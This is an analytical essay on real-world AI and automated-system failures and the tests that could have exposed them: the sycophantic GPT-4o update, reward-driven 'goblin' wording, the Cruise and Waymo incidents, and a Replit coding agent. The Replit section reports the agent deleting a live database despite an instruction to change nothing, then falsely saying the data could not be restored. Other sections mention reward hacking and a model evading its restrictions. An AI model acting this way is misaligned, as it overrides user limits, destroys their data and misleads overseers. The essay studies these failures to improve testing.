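The A/B test could not make up for the missing measurement. It compared the two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also the new reward signal, so a good result on them showed little more than that training had worked, as with the boat-racing agent's score. OpenAI also said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief A/B test would not reveal those changes either.

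A direct test would have been easy to run. Testers could have written prompts in which a user describes an obviously bad plan, then counted how often each version endorsed it. If, hypothetically, the old version endorsed 10 percent of the plans and the new one 30 percent, about 60 prompts per version would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The actual change became clear within three days of ordinary use, so it would probably have shown up in a test of a few hundred prompts.

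The decision to overrule the testers is harder to judge. Willison called it the biggest miss, and OpenAI could easily have spent a few more days investigating their doubts. But the testers had not identified the fault. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also did not say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were only weak evidence of a problem.

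If OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, it might not have had to choose between its testers' judgment and its metrics. Testers are still worth listening to, because they can react to a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat dishonesty, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measurement or the testers' judgement. The company planned to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

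There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test on which GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, although OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over dishonesty, as the new policy would require.

A test for sycophancy does not help with the next unexpected habit, however, and users noticed one within seven months of the rollback.

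### A reward for mentioning goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. When the company investigated the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases did not seem alarming, but staff and users noticed a larger one with GPT-5.4.

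The first clue to the cause was that the words were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so its replies contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as all other replies.

OpenAI then compared replies from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with the creature words higher. This effect was unintentional and arose because the signal favoured playful language, which included metaphors about creatures.

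Engineers applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning made the words more common, some of the model's replies became examples for later training by imitation, and that training made the words more common still.

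Correcting the habit took several months. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This time employees noticed the habit while testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

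Developers could probably have found the change earlier with an affordable test that gives the old and new models the same prompts and compares how often each word appears. They wouldn't need to know in advance which words matter, but they would need a strict threshold. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 5 percent significance level would flag about 2,500 words by chance, while a level of one in a million would flag about 0.05. OpenAI later found that its automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, which also suggests that open-ended comparisons can reveal behaviors nobody is tracking.

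The goblin behaviour did little harm, but the case is useful because OpenAI traced it to a particular reward. The GPT-4o update included several changes, and OpenAI described one of them, the user-feedback signal, as a likely contributor to the failure.

### The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the lane next to a Cruise car hit a pedestrian one car length ahead of it and threw her into its path. The engineering firm Exponent studied the crash for an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. The car detected the first collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it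 also hit her.

The second injury was avoidable. Cruise said that its car had mistaken the frontal impact for a side collision, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived. Cruise explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the federal road-safety regulator), that its collision software could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump, because a stopped car may cause another crash, but it can kill someone trapped under the car.

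Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash, according to Luu, who summarised the law firm's report. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that California regulators suspended the company's permits. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers the software in 950 vehicles, is dated 2 November. By then Cruise had a corrected version, which it first installed in test cars with human supervisors.

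The recall filing gives no cause for the fault, and Quinn Emanuel left questions about the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise had ever simulated a person under one of its cars. They also don't know how much reinforcement learning shaped the collision software, so the crash is not evidence that a learned policy exploited a reward.

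Random simulated driving would almost never produce this sequence, because one car has to throw a pedestrian in front of another. Testers could instead have started each episode just after an impact, varied where the person lay and what the sensors could detect, and checked whether the car stayed still. Uesato and colleagues tested their simulated humanoid similarly, by choosing its starting pose in each episode.

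Testing what a system does after a collision takes little effort once somebody thinks of it, but a team focused on avoiding collisions can easily overlook it. If the simulator ends each episode at the first contact, the tests can't reveal dangerous movements that would come afterwards.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm to warn drivers that children may be crossing. In Texas, for example, drivers who stop for these signals must remain stopped. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began stopping for school buses and then driving past them while the signals were still active.

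Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it on. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from combining changes that had each seemed reasonable separately.

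Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. Events then followed quickly:

- 22 September: Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case that the company later linked to the fault.
- October: engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause.
- 17 October: NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta.
- 30 October: Waymo decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule.
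- 5 to 17 November: Waymo updated the affected cars in stages.
- 10 December: Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

By this account, Waymo corrected the fault eight weeks after the first known case. No car hit anyone, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

Waymo's driving record did not reveal that its cars would drive around stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the cars had passed 100 million miles in July. They drove those miles on earlier releases, which lacked the new prediction method. Crash statistics could not reveal the fault either, because it had caused no crashes. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). That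 comparison can be accurate even if the cars often break the law around buses.

The Austin school district found Waymo cars illegally passing its buses when staff checked bus camera recordings after hearing about the Atlanta incident. Bus drivers had not reported any of the cases, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November, staff had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, according to the district's letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one recording, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

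### Did the school-bus correction work?

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction, since the rollout continued until 17 November. But violations continued after that, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, including one on 12 January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

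In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If the problem ended then, correcting it took closer to six months than eight weeks. The lack of citations doesn't prove that it ended, though, because someone has to record and report a violation, and schools close for much of the summer.

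The August release may not explain all the cases. Austin recorded violations as early as the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo installed the release widely. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Some of these cars probably passed buses for other reasons, which correcting the August fault would not have fixed.

One later case, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

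A simulation that assumes the human assistant answers correctly would miss this failure. Testers would have to simulate human mistakes too, or test the car and its assistants together, as researchers studying sepsis advice had to do with doctors and software.

### What Waymo had tested

According to the recall report, the correction passed validation before Waymo installed it, but the report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation. The recall report does not mention reinforcement learning, and it is not publicly known whether Waymo used it to train the part of the software that failed.

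A practical test for the August fault seems possible, because a stopped school bus is a familiar situation with a clear legal rule. Waymo could replay recorded bus encounters through each new release and check whether the car stays stopped. Replay often misleads because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car, but here the recording stays accurate until the car moves, and moving too early is the failure being tested. If a release drove on in one encounter out of 100, replaying 300 encounters would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault.

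Waymo may have run a test like this with recordings that did not include the arrangements that triggered the fault. In December 2025 it tested its software with school buses in Austin, and it told The Independent that it had collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its existing data lacked some of the variation found on real buses.

### A coding agent that deleted a live database

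Software agents can also do serious damage without breaking out of a sandbox, because users give them access to valuable data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies.

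Lemkin noticed the loss while working with the agent, and its replies to his questions confirmed that it had run the command. The replies also said, wrongly, that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began to separate development databases from the ones that serve an application's users. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

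It is not public which tests the agent had passed or how much reinforcement learning contributed to its decision to run the command. A sandbox test would have been simple to set up. Testers could give the agent a mock live database, tell it to change nothing, and compare the records before and after, as Uber's graders do. But if the agent rarely disobeyed, testers might need thousands of long sessions to see it.

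Separating the databases took less work than such a test and was effective regardless of how often the agent disobeyed. Developers do not need to know the exact probability of a failure before adding an ordinary access control that can prevent it.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and the missing test records leave some entries uncertain:

| Case | Behaviour nobody measured | Metric rewarded the fault | Situation absent from tests | Warning overruled |
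|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes | No sign of this | Yes, before release |
| Goblin metaphors | Yes | Yes | No sign of this | No, but staff judged the first rise minor |
| Cruise crash | Not public | No sign of this | Probably | No sign of this |
| Waymo and school buses | Not by crash counts | No sign of this | Possibly | Yes, after release |
| Replit data loss | Not public | Not public | Possibly | No sign of this |

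The last entry for Waymo refers to the Austin district's demand. Waymo kept driving during school hours after the district warned that the fix was not working. Waymo had its own evidence that performance was improving, so its decision resembles OpenAI's choice to trust its favourable results over its testers.

The same causes explain other failures. Nobody was measuring calculator hacking, and the Go programs were weak in positions that ordinary opponents never produced. OpenAI's long-running model got round its restrictions during long tasks that were unlike the company's earlier tests.

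More testing of the same kind would help with few of these causes. Running the A/B test on ten times as many users would have shown OpenAI more precisely how much people liked the flattering model. Simulating ten times as many ordinary journeys would probably not have included a case where a pedestrian was trapped under a Cruise car. A larger sample would help mainly if the tests could already produce the failure but did so too rarely, which may be true of the Replit agent.

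### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases became public because somebody noticed a failure and published it, and neither step is random. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects that many more violations happened where buses carry no enforcement cameras. If cars illegally passed 20 buses in each of two cities and only one city had cameras, only 20 of the 40 violations would be recorded, and the city with cameras would look more dangerous.

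Whether a failure becomes public also depends on the kind of system. Waymo and Cruise had to file reports when they recalled their software, but OpenAI had no comparable duty to explain the goblin references in its models' answers. A warning that managers overruled may stay secret unless the company discloses it. The number of cases listed under each cause therefore doesn't show how common that cause is.

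Calculating a failure rate requires the number of occasions on which the system could have failed, as well as a complete list of failures. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and a reliable count of violations, the regulator could calculate how often the cars passed a bus illegally and check whether the correction had reduced that rate.
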